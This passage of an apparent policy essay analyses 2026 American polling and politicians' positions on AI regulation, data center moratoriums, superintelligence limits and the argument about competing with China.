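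Many respondents also don't think the United States leads in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults on June 22–28 and found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought they were equal, and a third weren't sure. The best American models were in fact several months ahead. A question about giving up the American lead makes full sense only to people who think the United States has one. Those who believe China already leads may think that stricter rules would put little at risk, or that America must hurry to catch up.

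In the same conservative survey, 74 percent of Americans, and 66 percent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Many voters therefore seem to accept the China argument's premise that China can't be trusted to keep an agreement, but still reject its conclusion. Those views are consistent if they think safety rules are worth some loss of speed, but such distrust is a poor basis for a treaty.

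People in China may want limits too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found that agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese respondents may have been thinking of fraud or job losses, and they might hesitate to tell a stranger that they disagreed with a government that already regulates AI. The result suggests that agreeing to limits would not cause a public outcry in China, but it is weak evidence that Chinese leaders would agree to them.

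### How the 2028 Democrats answered

In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". It also asked whether they supported a data center moratorium, and whether they worried that regulation could cause the United States to lose the AI arms race.

None of them endorsed Sanders's proposal to halt the technology, but almost none criticized it. About half did not reply, including Kamala Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg, who had warned about China's progress in AI in the 2019 debate. Only Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, directly answered the question about a halt. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said, and argued that the time should go toward a plan for America's energy needs.

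The others mostly talked about electricity bills and local consent. Senators Cory Booker and Chris Van Hollen pointed to a bill that would make data centers pay their own energy costs. Senator Mark Kelly's office opposed putting data centers in "communities that don't want them". Even Ocasio-Cortez, who leads the moratorium bill in the House, declined through her chief of staff to comment on halting the technology. Khanna supported construction pauses in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin but did not directly address halting the technology itself.

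Axios quoted nothing new from any of them on the race itself. Murphy's office sent an earlier essay in which he questioned whether American values guided the industry.

These answers are consistent with the polls. Most Americans oppose a data center nearby, but only 30 percent in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI. The answers aren't proof that the China argument frightened anyone, because a candidate might also avoid supporting a halt to keep the backing of donors or the building trades. But a candidate who thought the argument was wrong could easily have said so. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, called the party "overly cautious" and asked what would happen if Vice President JD Vance endorsed a data center moratorium first.

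Carlson's worry is plausible because neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Republicans had a small advantage in a September New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In AP-NORC's poll later that month, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. But in another September poll, 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*).

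### Allies who distrust Beijing

Some of the Republicans who want limits on AI are more hostile to China than the executives who make the China argument. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and joint AI research with China. He also fought the ten-year ban on state AI laws. That September, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release.

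Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, campaigned against the same ban. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could do so safely. For years he has described the Chinese Communist Party as an enemy. Mike Rogers, the Michigan nominee who supported a one-year data center moratorium, led the congressional investigators who called Huawei a security threat in 2012.

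These men are useful allies for Sanders because they are hard to accuse of being soft on Beijing. They accept that the United States and China are rivals and that a Chinese lead would be bad. They reply that the United States should hold China back by denying it chips and research, and that technology companies have no right to cite China as a reason to avoid regulation while selling to Chinese customers. This reply can work as a defense of safety testing, which need not delay American companies much. It is doubtful as a defense of a long pause, because China makes some of its own chips and already has many American ones.

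Other Republicans reached similar positions for reasons other than China. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis supported privacy rules and limits on data centers so that Floridians would not become "road kill with this AI revolution". *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* (Rosen, 2026) also noted unease among rural residents of Republican states.

The alliance between Republicans and left-wing critics is weakest on international agreements. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Hawley's bill would have ended the kind of joint research that Sanders's Chinese guests proposed. The two groups can pass testing laws and local moratoriums without agreeing on whether to work with other countries,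 but they would have to agree on that before a ban on superintelligence could bind China.
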